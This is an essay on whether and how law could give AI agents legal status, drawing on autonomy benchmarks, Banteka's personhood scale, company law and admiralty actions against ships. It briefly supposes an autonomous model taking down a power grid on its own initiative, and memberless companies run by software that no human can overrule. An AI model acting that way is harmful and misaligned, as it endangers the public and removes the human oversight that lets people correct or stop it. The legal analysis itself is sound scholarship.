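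The scale is also uneven. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that tasks taking humans between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Raising an AI's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Horizons are also currently growing about tenfold a year, so if the threshold were fixed, ordinary models would soon pass one that only the best models pass today.

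METR also tested models on tasks that call for judgment. It asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. Running a business involves a good deal of similar work that can't be checked automatically, though Kinniment and colleagues found that models were improving on hard-to-score tasks too.

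The *Remote Labor Index*, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, is closer to commercial work. It gives AI agents real paid freelance projects and measures how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for two other leading models in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. The index provides evidence mostly about subgoals, because the agent has to get from a client's brief to a finished product. Each project ends with delivery, so the score shows little about persistence and nothing about how an agent operates when its owner is absent.

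Both benchmarks measure success, not independence. An agent that places a thousand foolish orders unsupervised is operating independently, and its suppliers may need a remedy more than if it were good at its job. Luna's failure to make a profit doesn't make it any less independent. As benchmark scores rise, though, firms have more reason to leave agents alone. Nobody designed either benchmark or the shop as a legal test. METR designed its tasks to track how far AI might speed up AI research, and Andon Labs calls its shop an experiment.

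### Banteka's sliding scale

American courts have rarely considered autonomy when deciding whether an artificial entity is a legal person. The legal scholar Nadia Banteka collected fifty-three decisions on that question, from the Supreme Court down to lower state courts, and found thirty-two conditions on which the judges relied. Autonomy came up in only one decision (2%), although scholars who write about AI personhood tend to discuss it, along with intelligence and awareness. The most common condition, in 47% of the cases, was that a statute conferred personhood. The entity's right to sue and be sued came next, in 40%, and in 15% the court read the entity into a statute that did not mention it.

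Banteka concludes that the case law does not support personhood for AI and should make legislators hesitate to grant it. The cases show that autonomy isn't the test now, but they are weaker evidence that it would be a bad test, because they concerned corporations, public bodies and similar entities. Everyone knew that humans directed these entities, so judges had no reason to ask whether they operated independently. Banteka also points out that some of the conditions for personhood are circular. An entity can usually sue because it is a legal person, so its right to sue can hardly explain why it is one.

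Several courts asked whether an entity, usually a governmental one, was an "independent unit", by which they meant separate from a larger body. A judge can often settle that by reading a charter, but a charter doesn't show how much an AI agent decides for itself.

Regulators have graded the autonomy of vehicles with some success. Banteka cites the US Department of Transportation's six levels, which run from Level 0, where a human does all the driving, to Level 5, where the system can do everything a human driver could in any conditions. This works because driving is one activity that regulators can divide into known tasks. A registry could do the same for a purchasing agent by asking who picks the supplier, who agrees the price and who releases the payment, but it would struggle to divide up the work of an agent whose only instruction was to make money.

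Even if a registry could grade autonomy, lawmakers would still need to decide what legal status a high grade should bring. In a later chapter, *Legal Personhood and AI* (2024), Banteka rejects a yes-or-no answer and plots personhood on two axes. One is the size and quality of the bundle of rights and obligations, and the other is how far an entity has characteristics courts might look for, such as autonomy. Most people who imagine such a scale assume that a more autonomous system gets a fuller status.

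Banteka reverses the usual scale, under which more independent AI systems get broader legal personhood. *Examining Batenka's Legal Personhood Framework for Models* (whose title misspells the name) quotes Banteka's view that the bundle should be "narrower the more they exhibit these characteristics". The reason is liability, because if an AI system's personhood shields its developer from claims, the usual scale most protects the developers of the systems that are hardest to control.

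*Examining Batenka's Legal Personhood Framework for Models* illustrates this with a power cut. On the usual scale, a developer is liable if its present-day model tells a user how to take down the local grid and the user does it, but not if a later, highly autonomous model takes down the grid of its own accord. Developers would then have a reason to release the more dangerous system. If the scale is inverted, the developer is liable in the second case but not the first, so it has to test the autonomous model carefully before releasing it.

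That objection to the usual scale is convincing, but the inverted scale, taken literally, would give the widest personhood to the simplest software. Air Canada's chatbot would be a better candidate than Luna, and the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, which the tribunal found remarkable, would become a good one. The idea makes more sense as a limit on lawmakers, who could still give an AI system legal status for other reasons but should not expand that status because the system is autonomous.

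The critique also lists cases that the inverted scale handles badly. The developer may be bankrupt, dead, unknown or another AI. Making the developer answer for an agent it can no longer restrain could even benefit the agent, which could take risks at someone else's expense. These cases show that developer liability is not enough by itself, but they don't justify returning to the usual scale, since giving an ownerless agent more rights would not compensate its victims.

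It also objects that Banteka's scale leaves out moral status. An AI system that could suffer might also be highly autonomous, and would then get the least protection. A system whose only legal options were being property or being deleted would also have less reason to cooperate with human institutions. The objection about suffering is fair, but it supports protecting sentient systems regardless of how independently they operate.

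### Which thing is the agent?

So far "the agent" has meant Luna, but it isn't obvious what Luna is. In *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025) hold that only "suitably individuated" AI systems could be legal persons, and note that the literature has not settled which systems or instances would qualify. This is a practical problem as well as a philosophical one, because a claimant has to name a defendant.

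If Luna ordered $8,000 worth of candles in August and the local maker delivered them but never got paid, the maker would sue Andon Labs under current law. If a statute made the agent the defendant instead, at least four things could count as the agent.

The maker might sue the model's weights, the numbers produced in training that determine how the model responds. In August these were the weights of Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic owns them, and many other customers were using them too. Anthropic would in effect have to defend a lawsuit over a shop's candle bill, and an order to disable the weights would cut off customers with no connection to the shop. The order wouldn't even stop Luna, which was running on a different model by December.

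A single running copy would be a much narrower defendant. A company can start many copies from the same weights, and the one that ordered the candles might have stopped running within minutes. The candle maker would then win a judgment against something that no longer existed and had never had a bank account.

The third candidate is the running copy together with its tools and memory: the email account, the card, the stored records and the standing instructions. This is what a customer means by "Luna", and it can outlast a change of model. A judgment against it could freeze the card and hold Luna to the promises in its emails, whichever model was in use. It is the most sensible choice of the four, but its boundaries are unclear. If Andon Labs wiped the memory and kept the name, or copied the records to a second shop, a court would have to decide whether the debt went with the name or with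 the records. The judgment would reach the remaining money only if the law treated it as Luna's rather than Andon Labs's.

Or the defendant might be a group. At a café in the same experiment, Fortune reports, a "lead agent" advertised for a barista, screened the applicants, interviewed them by phone and made the offers. The word "lead" suggests that other agents work under it. Suppose that one agent chose the candles, another placed the order and a third failed to pay. A judgment against the whole group would spare the maker from proving which agent went wrong, and could bind every account the agents used. But somebody would have to decide whether the group included an agent that had worked for it for an afternoon, or one that also served another business. Copies and groups also make it easy to leave debts with an agent that nobody needs any more.

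Measured independence also depends on which unit is treated as the agent. Weights stored on a disk do nothing. A running copy may act alone but lasts only minutes, while the copy with its tools and memory may last for months. A group can work for weeks without a human even if every member except the lead agent only follows orders. A legislature therefore has to choose the unit before it can apply any of the five components, and a registry would have to record that unit in a form that someone like a candle maker could find.

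### Independence by design

Whatever unit a legislature chose, the developer would still have much control over how independent it looked. Luna needed a human to remind it of the attendance policy before it recommended dismissing a worker. Pandey (2026), in *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*, treats this as a sign that agents struggle to act without direct prompts. But Andon Labs could have set a timer to send Luna its own policies every Monday. The same model might then have recommended the dismissal weeks earlier without a human prompt, and so would have counted as more independent.

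A firm can just as easily make an agent look less independent by requiring an employee to click "approve" on every order above $50. On paper, a human then supervises each of these orders, even if the employee approves four hundred a day and reads none of them.

Any legal consequence that depends on independence will therefore influence how firms build their agents. If independence shielded developers from liability, the easiest way to get that protection would be to remove the approval step, which may be the step that would have prevented the harm. Under Banteka's inverted scale, a developer seeking the same protection would instead want a human whose approval is a formality. A court could test whether the employee really reviewed the orders by asking how long she spent on each one and how many she refused, but the firm holds those records, and the candle maker has only an invoice and a few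 emails.

The cost of proving independence matters most in small disputes. If Moffatt had needed to prove how autonomous Air Canada's chatbot was, hiring an expert would probably have cost more than the airline had to pay. A legislature that still wanted the test could at least put the burden of proof on whoever would benefit from a finding of independence, usually the firm.

Some facts about an agent are much easier to establish than its independence, such as whose name is on the card, who pays for the model, who signed the lease and who can switch the agent off. For Luna, the answer is the same company in nearly every case. A court could learn that from a few contracts and would then have a defendant without deciding how independent Luna was.

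## What does the company show about status without a mind?

Those contracts would lead the candle maker to Andon Labs, a company that is a legal person but has no mind either. People who want legal status for AI agents usually start by comparing them to companies. The comparison supports their case only if AI agents share whatever makes a company a legal person, which has very little to do with how the company makes decisions.

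### What incorporation does

Suppose four people run a bakery together and then turn it into a company. The company can be sued in its own name, so an unpaid flour supplier sues one defendant instead of four. The company, not the bakers, owns the oven and holds the lease. If one baker dies or sells her shares, the company keeps the oven, and its lease and contracts continue without renegotiation. If the business fails, the supplier can claim the oven but not the bakers' homes, a rule called limited liability.

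In *The Essential Role of Organizational Law*, Hansmann and Kraakman (2000) use the term "asset partitioning" for the separation of a firm's property from its owners' property. Limited liability keeps the firm's creditors away from the owners' personal assets, and the reverse protection keeps the owners' personal creditors away from the firm's assets. They argue that the reverse protection matters more, although limited liability gets most of the attention. If one of the bakers runs up gambling debts, the casino can't take the oven. It can at most take over her shares, and it could generally break up the company only if she held about half of them or more.

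The flour supplier can therefore give the bakery credit without asking about the bakers' private lives. Hansmann and Kraakman give the example of a business that owns both hotels and oil fields. A firm that supplies linen to the hotels can judge how well they are doing but knows nothing about oil. If one corporation owns everything, a bad year in the oil fields could leave the linen bill unpaid. If the hotels have their own corporation, the supplier only has to watch the hotels, and will probably offer better terms. But with separate corporations, owners who see the hotels failing may be tempted to move money out of the hotel company before its creditors can claim it.

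Owners could limit their liability to suppliers by putting a clause in every contract. The reverse protection requires a general rule of law, because an agreement between the bakers and their suppliers does not bind the casino. *Organizational Law as Commitment Device* (2017) disputes the theory but grants that it has "achieved unrivaled supremacy among business law scholars".

This analysis is useful for thinking about AI agents because it separates legal status from the liability shield. An American general partnership has its own property, and its creditors have first claim on that property, but they can also pursue the partners personally. From 1849 to 1931, California made shareholders liable for a corporation's unpaid debts in proportion to their holdings, so someone with 5% of the shares owed 5% of those debts. A legislature could likewise give an AI agent's funds a separate status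 and still leave its owner liable for any debts those funds don't cover.

Hansmann and Kraakman also say that before others will deal with a firm, it needs somebody with authority to commit it to contracts and a pool of assets to back its promises. Independent operation might help an agent make contracts, but on their account separate assets are what make something a legal entity.

### Salomon's boot company

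English judges considered something like an independence test in the 1890s. Aron Salomon had made boots in Whitechapel, east London, for over thirty years. Four of his sons worked for him and kept pressing for a share in the business, and in July 1892 he turned it into a company. The Companies Act of 1862 required seven people to sign the founding document and take at least one share each, so Salomon, his wife, his daughter and four sons each signed for one share. Salomon then took another 20,000, giving him 20,001 of the 20,007 shares.

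The company bought the business from Salomon for over £39,000, a price that even a judge who sided with him thought extravagant. Part of the price was £10,000 in debentures, secured loans that the company had to repay before its ordinary debts. Then the boot trade slumped, workers went on strike, and the company failed with its warehouses full of unsaleable stock. Its assets didn't cover the debentures in full, so its unsecured creditors got nothing. The liquidator winding up the company asked the courts to make Salomon pay £7,733 of its debts.

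The lower courts agreed. The trial judge held that the company was just Salomon under another name and had acted as his agent. In the Court of Appeal, Lord Justice Lopes reasoned that Parliament had meant the act for seven independent members with "a mind and a will of their own", not for one man and his puppets.

The House of Lords reversed them in *Salomon v A Salomon & Co Ltd*, which was decided in November 1896 but is usually cited by its year of publication, 1897. All six judges agreed that the act required seven members with a share each. It did not require them to be independent, to have a substantial stake or to take any part in the business. Lord Macnaghten remarked that the founders of almost every company made up the number with clerks or friends. Lord Halsbury thought the trial judge had contradicted himself by treating the company as Salomon's agent. If the company existed, the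 business belonged to it and not to Salomon, and a company that did not exist could not be anyone's agent.

Lord Macnaghten wrote that "the company attains maturity on its birth." From the day of registration it was a different person in law from its founders, even if the same man went on running the same business. The Court of Appeal had in effect required a company to have some will apart from its founder's before it could protect him, but the House of Lords refused to add that condition. Lord Herschell warned that many respectable banks and industrial firms would also fail it, because their partners had turned them into companies in the same way.

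### Theories of the company

Lawyers have long argued about what a company is, and Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths?*, sets out the main theories. According to the concession theory, a company is a grant by the state. According to the closely related fiction theory, it is a pretend person, or in the US Supreme Court's words of 1819, an "artificial being, invisible, intangible, and existing only in contemplation of law". Under the aggregate theory, "the company" is shorthand for people who have agreed to act together. Realists hold that an organised group can be an agent with interests and decisions that are not simply those of its members.

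Only the realist theory bases a company's status on its capacity to act, so it would help an AI agent most. Its best-known modern defence is *Group Agency* (2011), by the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit. In the kind of case they rely on, three directors might each support buying a machine only if it is both safe and affordable. Ann thinks it is both, Ben thinks it is safe but too expensive, and Cara thinks it is affordable but dangerous. Two directors therefore believe it is safe and two believe it is affordable, so if the board votes on safety and price separately and follows the results, it will buy the machine even though most directors oppose buying it. This means a group can't adopt the majority view on every question and be sure its decisions will be consistent. List and Pettit conclude that a group that keeps its decisions consistent can be a real agent.

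An AI agent that keeps track of its situation and acts on its goals might qualify as an agent by the same standard. But the law has not followed the realist theory. Salomon's company became a legal person as soon as it was registered, before it had decided anything, and Salomon still controlled it afterwards. A street gang with a firm chain of command may make decisions as a group for years without becoming a legal person. If legal personhood depended on the capacity to act, the gang would qualify and Salomon's company would not have qualified when it was registered.

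The aggregate theory doesn't fit Salomon's company well either, since six of its seven members contributed little more than their signatures. The concession theory fits best, because the company came into existence when Salomon completed the steps Parliament had laid down. Chesterman likewise concludes that recognition as a legal person is "in the gift of the state", whatever theorists think an organisation deserves. The American decisions that Banteka collected also support this view.

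None of this establishes which entities a legislature should give the status to. A realist could argue that lawmakers were wise to give it to organisations that can make commitments and answer for breaking them, and should now do the same for AI agents. But even List and Pettit, the best-known defenders of realism, do not think that being an agent settles what rights a group should have. They would give a group rights only as far as this serves the interests of individuals, so they too ask the functionalists' question of whom the status would benefit.

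### How the law limits abuse

The judges in Salomon's case were uneasy about the unpaid creditors. Lord Macnaghten called it "a great scandal" that debenture-holders usually took everything when a company failed. But Lord Herschell replied that nobody had to trade with a limited company, and that anyone who did could first look up its capital and owners. That is a fair answer to a leather merchant deciding whether to give credit, but not to a pedestrian injured by the company, who never chose to deal with it.

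A taxi ran down John Walkovszky in New York City and severely injured him. The cab belonged to Seon Cab Corporation, which owned two cabs and apparently carried only the state minimum insurance of $10,000 per cab. According to Walkovszky's complaint, William Carlton held shares in Seon and nine similar corporations, each with two cabs, and all ten shared their finances, supplies, repairs, employees and garages. Walkovszky sued the corporations and Carlton personally.

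In *Walkovszky v Carlton* (1966), Walkovszky asked the New York Court of Appeals to pierce the corporate veil, which means ignoring a company's separate status so that a creditor can reach the assets of whoever is behind it. Judge Fuld wrote for the majority that courts would do this to prevent fraud or achieve a fair result, but that the facts in the complaint did not justify it. If Carlton's ten corporations were fragments of one larger business, Walkovszky might reach that business's assets. To reach Carlton's own money, he would have to show that Carlton was using the corporations to do business for himself, for instance by moving personal funds in and out of them as it suited him.

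Carlton wasn't liable just because Seon had too little money and insurance to pay for the injury. Fuld pointed out that a ruling against Carlton on that ground would also have applied to thousands of drivers who owned their cabs through companies with the same minimum cover. He said the legislature should raise the $10,000 minimum if it was too low. The court left Walkovszky free to file a better complaint.

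Judge Keating dissented, arguing that the organisers had deliberately given the corporations too little capital and then drained their income, leaving only the cabs, which were apparently mortgaged. In his view, the legislature had required minimum insurance so that victims would get something from owners who could afford no more, not to protect owners whose profits would have paid for better insurance.

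The Ackermans, the fleet owners in the New York Supreme Court case *Teller v. Clear Service Co* (1958), had gone much further and formed 150 corporations. The corporation whose taxi caused the accident owned two cabs worth $2,300 each, and a bond guaranteed up to $5,000 for injury to one person. Someone badly hurt by that taxi could therefore expect at most $9,600, while the other corporations stayed in business.

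The owner of a thousand AI agents could put each in its own company in the same way. A court that followed Fuld would ask whether she had kept her money separate from the companies' money, not whether each company could pay for the damage its agent might do. Veil-piercing is a remedy for misuse of the corporate form, and a company can be badly underfunded without that kind of misuse. With so little at stake, the owner would also have less reason to be careful.

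Companies can also be held criminally liable. In *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v. United States* (1909), the US Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a railroad whose assistant traffic manager had given illegal rebates on sugar shipments. The railroad objected that a fine would really punish innocent shareholders. The court held that Congress could make a company answer for crimes its employees committed in the course of their work. American prosecutors have relied on that principle ever since.

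The railroad was guilty because of what a human being had done. When an offence requires intent, prosecutors usually need an employee who had it, and then attribute that employee's act and intent to the company. If an AI agent had arranged the rebates on its own initiative, there might have been no employee with the required intent.

### A company with no members

Salomon needed seven people to form a company, but Bayern (2014) argued in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* that an American company might not need any to keep going. Bitcoin had made it possible for software to hold and spend money without a bank, and Bayern proposed giving such software a limited liability company, or LLC. An LLC is a flexible kind of company whose owners, the members, set most of its internal rules in a private contract called the operating agreement.

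Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, describes the procedure in four steps:

1. A founder registers an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The founder adopts an operating agreement under which the LLC will do whatever a particular software system decides.
3. The founder transfers the system's hardware, and any intellectual property that restricts its use, to the LLC.
4. The founder leaves the LLC, which now has no members.

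The LLC can still own property, make contracts and go to court, but nobody inside it can overrule the software. Bayern calls this "a very close surrogate for legal personhood", because the LLC, not the software, is the legal person. The software could be as simple as a program that holds money until a sale goes through, and a written procedure that humans carried out would also work. Bayern's argument therefore doesn't base legal status on independent operation. As in 1892, registration creates the legal person, and the operating agreement then puts the software in charge of it.

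Step 4 is the controversial one. Under the uniform LLC act, a model statute for the states, an LLC normally dissolves after 90 days in a row without members. Bayern reads this as a default rule that the operating agreement can change. Even if an LLC dissolved, it would continue to exist while somebody wound up its affairs, which can take years.

Bayern also describes versions that keep some members. The founder could set up two LLCs, make each a member of the other and then leave both. Or the founder could pay 20 of 1,000 scattered members to vote against everything, and then have the operating agreement require 990 members to approve any new decision. Only one state would have to allow these arrangements, because American courts generally apply the law of the state that registered a company to its internal affairs. It is unclear how far other countries would tolerate new uses of a foreign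 type of company, according to a post on the University of Oxford's law blog (2016).

Gervais and Nay (2023) brought the idea to a wider audience with *Artificial Intelligence and Interspecific Law*, published in *Science*. They wrote that entities not directed by humans might for the first time enter the legal system as a new "species" of legal subject. In a newspaper article, they explained that in some states an LLC can already be left without a human owner, for example when all the partners have died. They preferred regulating such entities to banning the development of powerful AI. They argued that developers could build knowledge of the law into AI agents, and that putting an AI in a legal form would create "targets for legal action". But an entity that can be sued may still have little to pay with, as Seon Cab Corporation did.

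Some critics think the courts wouldn't allow a memberless company. Bayern, who mainly answers Scherer's *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018), reports two objections. The first is based on the wording of the statutes. New York, for example, defines an LLC as an organisation "of one or more persons", so Scherer argues that a company without members is no longer an LLC. The second is that the technique would defeat the purpose of the statutes even if their wording allowed it, and judges would reject the result as absurd.

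Bayern replies that a definition cannot override a statute's operative rules. New York's own act allows an LLC without members to continue in some situations, and Virginia lets people create an LLC before it has any members. On absurdity, Bayern asks what a judge would do if a robot's LLC bought a house for $350,000 and the neighbours found out and sued eight months later, when the house was worth $390,000. It would be odd to return the house to the seller and let him keep the money too. Bayern doubts that the neighbours would have any claim. Bayern also notes that lawyers once regarded the single-member company as a dubious loophole.

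This is a good answer to the argument from definitions, but a weaker one to the argument from purpose. When lawyers create an LLC without members, they usually mean to hold it until somebody wants to use it. A 90-day grace period gives a dead owner's heirs time to take over. A judge could accept both temporary gaps and still reject one designed to be permanent. The robot's house is also a favorable example, because the seller was paid. A judge would have a much stronger reason to step in if the LLC had cheated its customers and there was nobody left to question. Because fraud requires human intent, memberless companies might make it too hard to police, but Bayern sets that question aside.

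The two LLCs that own each other would be harder to stop, because each has a member. A judge who objected would have to look past the formal membership and ask who was really in charge, which the House of Lords refused to do in Salomon's case.

The legal scholar Lynn LoPucki objects for a different reason. According to Brensing's summary, LoPucki fears that people would use such companies to evade responsibility and commit crimes, and wants legislatures to stop algorithms from setting them up without adequate human oversight. Bayern agrees that lawmakers could prevent such companies by changing the statutes. *Autonomous Corporate Personhood* (Reyes, 2021) reports that several states have instead changed their business law to accommodate companies run entirely by computer code. The Delaware draft would let an AI agent manage a company openly.

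### The humans behind the company

Chesterman thinks the comparison with companies fails however a legislature arranges the details. A company is a collection of human beings, and investigators can ultimately trace its decisions to particular people, whereas an AI system is an artefact whose behaviour may be opaque even to its makers. Giving it personhood could let developers use it to avoid accountability and would risk "responsibility without retribution". In *Beyond Personhood*, Baeyaert (2025) adds that directors and officers owe legal duties that keep a company under human control. They can go to prison if they use a company to commit fraud, but an AI agent cannot be imprisoned.

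But tracing a company's conduct to a human being doesn't make that human pay. Walkovszky blamed Carlton for the way the taxi business was set up, and the court still protected Carlton's money. Company law normally protects managers as well as owners. Hansmann and Kraakman note that in nearly all standard types of company or partnership-like entity, creditors cannot collect the firm's debts from a manager's own assets. The firm's property backs its promises, and Hansmann and Kraakman consider personal punishment or public shaming a poor substitute for it. For someone who needs compensation, an AI-run company with $1 million set aside would be a better defendant than a human-run company with two mortgaged taxis.

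Money can't do everything that punishment does, though. Hansmann and Kraakman were explaining why people can trust a firm's promises, not what stops its managers from committing fraud. Shareholders who lose money to a fine can replace the managers, but a memberless company has nobody to do that. If its software kept breaking the law, a court could dissolve the company or seize its assets. Whether that threat would change the software's behaviour in advance would depend on how its designers had built it.

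Chesterman's objection is therefore strongest against Bayern's memberless company. It is weaker against an ordinary company that lets an AI agent make its decisions, because people still own that company, choose the agent and can switch it off. They may not have intended what the agent did, so prosecutors might need a new offence, such as leaving an agent in charge of a business without adequate supervision, and lawmakers would have to decide whom it covered. The University of Oxford post warned that managers might come to rely on a useful system so heavily that only its programmers had any real influence over the company, and company law has few rules about programmers.

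Chesterman accepts that lawmakers could create corporate structures for AI systems if such structures proved necessary, provided that any limit on liability was transparent and followed the rules that bind other companies. Chesterman also wants strict duties of oversight and money set aside to pay for possible harm. Like Brensing's plan for a human-controlled holding company, this would keep people overseeing the AI and money available for compensation, without making the AI itself a legal person.

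## What does the ship show about suing a thing?

While company law gives a creditor an entity to sue, admiralty law, the law of ships and the sea, lets a creditor sue an object. This is called an action in rem, Latin for "against a thing", and the court can sell the object if nobody pays. Leibo and colleagues propose something similar for AI agents that nobody appears to own. They point out that maritime law adopted actions in rem because a ship can do immense harm while its owner is far away or hidden behind shell companies, not because anyone thought ships were conscious.

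### How a creditor sues a ship

Suppose a freighter runs down a fishing boat off Sydney and keeps going. The freighter flies the Liberian flag, and its owner is a Marshall Islands company with no other property. The fishing boat's owner could spend years pursuing that company, but she can sue the freighter instead.

Someone suing a ship first needs a maritime claim, a kind of claim that a court may hear against a ship. The strongest kind is a maritime lien, which attaches to the ship when the damage happens and stays attached even if the ship is sold. Australia's list of maritime liens, which the Federal Court of Australia set out in *Tisand (Pty) Ltd v The Owners of the Ship MV "Cape Moreton"* (2005), includes salvage, damage done by a ship and the crew's wages. Someone with a weaker claim, such as an unpaid fuel bill, can generally sue the ship only if the debtor still owns it, or leases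 and crews it, when the suit begins.

Tisand had the weaker kind of claim. It was against Freya, a Liberian company that had sold the *Cape Moreton* for $7.2 million. The buyer had paid and taken delivery by 25 May 2004. Tisand sued the ship on 3 June and had it arrested five days later. The Liberian register still listed Freya as the owner when Tisand sued, but the court set the writ aside because Freya no longer owned the ship. A sailor with unpaid wages could still have had the ship arrested.

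When the freighter next enters port, the boat's owner gets an arrest warrant from the court, and the ship is not allowed to sail. She doesn't have to find the ship's owners first, because she can sue "the owners of the ship" without naming them. They usually come forward, since an idle ship earns nothing while its crew and berth still cost money. They can free it by posting security, typically a guarantee from a bank or insurer to pay whatever she wins, and the lawsuit then goes on without the ship. But the court may not release a ship right away. In November 2026, a judge refused to release the tanker *Atlantic Asphalt* after it hit a docked river cruise ship, as The Maritime Executive reported in *Judge Denies Release of Tanker as Owners Seek to Limit Liabilities*.

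If nobody comes forward, the court can give judgment against the ship and sell it. The buyer gets a title free of all earlier claims, as *Admiralty Jurisdiction (Part 2)* explains, so bidders needn't worry about unknown debts. The creditors then claim against the sale money. Countries rank these claims differently, but a common order is the cost of the arrest and sale, then maritime liens, then mortgages, then all other claims.

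If the freighter sells for $5 million, the money pays $300,000 in court costs, $700,000 in crew wages and $2 million for the damage to the fishing boat. A bank with a $4 million mortgage gets the remaining $2 million, and the fuel supplier gets nothing. Crews rely on this procedure when an owner becomes insolvent. The Maritime Executive's *Dutch Court Auctions Bulkers for Crew Wages as Fraud Allegations Loom* describes a November 2026 court sale of a bankrupt company's ships to cover unpaid crew wages.

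If the sale doesn't cover the claims and the owner never appeared in court, the unpaid creditors have to sue the owner separately. An owner who appears to defend the ship usually becomes personally liable too.

### Is the ship the wrongdoer?

American judges have often written as if the ship itself had committed the wrong. In June 1840 Captain Joseph Nunez left New York in the *Malek Adhel*, a merchant brig bound for the Pacific coast, and over the next few weeks he attacked several British, American and Portuguese vessels for no clear reason. An American warship seized the brig in Brazil. Everyone agreed that its owners, a firm of New York merchants, had neither planned nor authorised the attacks. The US Supreme Court still upheld the forfeiture of the brig in *United States v. Brig Malek Adhel* (1844).

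Justice Story wrote that the law treated the vessel "as the offender", whatever its owner had done. He quoted an earlier opinion by Chief Justice Marshall, who had conceded that "inanimate matter can commit no offence" but thought that the crew animated the ship. Story's own practical reason was that seizing the ship was the only adequate way to suppress such wrongs or compensate the victims, and that the ship was "the best and surest pledge" for that compensation. The owners kept their cargo because the piracy statute allowed only the vessel to be forfeited.

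The Court went further in *The China* (1868). A New York statute required foreign ships to take a licensed local pilot, and the first pilot to offer his services had a right to the job. In July 1863, a pilot taken on under this law grossly mismanaged the British steamship *China*, which hit and sank the brig *Kentucky*. The steamship's owners argued that nothing could be more unjust than to make them pay for damage caused by a man whom the law had forced on them.

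The Court held the ship liable anyway. It reasoned that a claim against the pilot alone would often be "a mere delusion" because he could not pay, especially when the loss was large. Between two innocent parties, it preferred to put the loss on the owners of the ship that had done the damage. Two justices agreed with the result but not the reasoning. They denied that the statute had forced the owners to give up control of the ship.

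*Tucker v. Alexandroff* (1902) contains the boldest statement of the American doctrine. A Russian conscript had come to Philadelphia to join the crew of a cruiser still under construction, and then deserted. The Court held that the unfinished cruiser was already a ship under a treaty on deserters, and remarked that launching gives a ship a personality of its own, so that it can make contracts and be sued in its own name. Lawyers have quoted the remark ever since, but the case did not involve a collision or a debt. The Court later wrote, in *Thames Towboat Co v. The Francis McDonald* (1920), that *Tucker* had to be read in light of its subject, the detention of a foreign seaman.

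Soon afterwards the Court refused to let the doctrine defeat the government's immunity. In *The Western Maid* (1922), claimants argued that ships in government service had done wrong in collisions, and that claims against them could be enforced once the ships left that service. Justice Holmes replied that a ship's personality was "a fiction not a fact", and that it would be strange for the law to create a fiction that produced this result.

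The House of Lords rejected the fiction more broadly in *The Indian Grace (No 2)* (decided in October 1997 but usually cited by its 1998 report). According to Lloyd's Maritime Law Newsletter's *Republic of India v India Steamship Co Ltd* (1997), the ship had loaded munitions in Sweden for India when the crew found a fire in one of the holds. They threw part of the cargo overboard. The Indian government sued the shipowner in India for the missing items and won about £7,200. It also brought an action in rem in England for the whole cargo, worth about £2.6 million.

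An English statute bars a second claim between the same parties once a foreign court has decided the first. India argued that the parties were different because it had sued the owner in one case and a ship in the other. Casemine's *Republic of India and Others v. India Steamship Company Ltd* reports that the House of Lords disagreed. The Lords held that an action in rem is in substance a claim against the owner, so both cases were between the same parties. On this procedural view, arresting a ship is a way to make its owner appear in court and to secure payment.

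The choice of theory can decide who pays. English courts at the time of *The China* held that a ship was not liable if its owners were not, so the *Kentucky*'s owners would have lost in London. The procedural view better explains why many countries let a creditor arrest a different ship belonging to the same owner. India had served its writ on a sister ship, which had not damaged the munitions. But the procedural view does not easily explain maritime liens, which bind a buyer who had nothing to do with the collision, and the Lords left liens out of their decision.

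The American theory would let a victim collect from an AI agent's assets even if its owner had done nothing wrong. The procedural view would use the agent mainly to bring a liable owner to court. Neither requires the agent to be a legal person with rights.

### The limit on what owners pay

Shipowners have long had a right to limit their liability. The US Supreme Court recounted in *The China* that, under medieval maritime law, creditors had first claim on the ship but could not reach the owner's other property. An owner could settle the debt by abandoning the ship to the creditors, and owed nothing if the ship sank.

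The American Limitation of Liability Act of 1851 preserves much of this. An owner can generally limit liability to the value of the ship after the accident, plus the money due for that voyage, unless the owner knew of the fault that caused the accident or was personally involved in it. Congress later required additional money for deaths and injuries on seagoing ships. Because the ship is valued after the accident, a worse wreck perversely leaves less money for claims. Many other countries instead base the limit on the ship's tonnage, which doesn't change when the ship is damaged.

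After the *Titanic* sank in 1912, its British owner asked an American court to apply the act. Little remained of the ship except some lifeboats, so even with fares and freight added, the fund came to about $92,000. Claims in the United States exceeded $16 million, so the fund would have paid less than one cent on the dollar. The Supreme Court ruled in 1914 that the owner could use the act, and in 1916 the claimants settled for $664,000, roughly four cents on the dollar.

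The claimants did much better after the container ship *Dali* struck Baltimore's Francis Scott Key Bridge on 26 March 2024 and killed six construction workers. Within a week, the ship's owner, Grace Ocean, and its manager, Synergy Marine, asked a federal court to limit their liability to about $43.7 million. They have since agreed to pay Maryland alone $2.25 billion, around fifty times that amount. They could get some of it back, as WCBM reported in *Dali companies could get money back under $2.25B MD settlement* (2026). The companies and their insurers also settled all the death and injury claims.

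The companies had a reason to pay more than the proposed limit, since they would have lost its protection if a court found that they had known of the faults. In July 2026, the city, the county and a group of businesses asked the judge to reject the limit, according to WCBM's *Baltimore, business owners fight Dali owners' bid to limit liability* (2026). Arresting and selling the ship could not have paid for the bridge, because even undamaged the *Dali* was worth perhaps $90 million. Most of the settlement money had to come from companies and insurers.

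By August only 10 of the original 54 civil claims remained, The Maritime Executive reported in *Judge Dismisses Most of Remaining Dali Civil Damage Claims*. On 25 August 2026 Judge James Bredar dismissed most of these under *Robins Dry Dock*, a 1927 Supreme Court decision that generally bars claimants from recovering financial losses caused by negligence unless their own property was damaged. Simpson (2026), in *Judge Throws Out Bulk of Economic Claims Over Baltimore Bridge Tragedy*, lists sugar and publishing firms and longshoremen among those whose claims were dismissed. Baltimore can still sue over a water main below the bridge, and four cargo claims remain.

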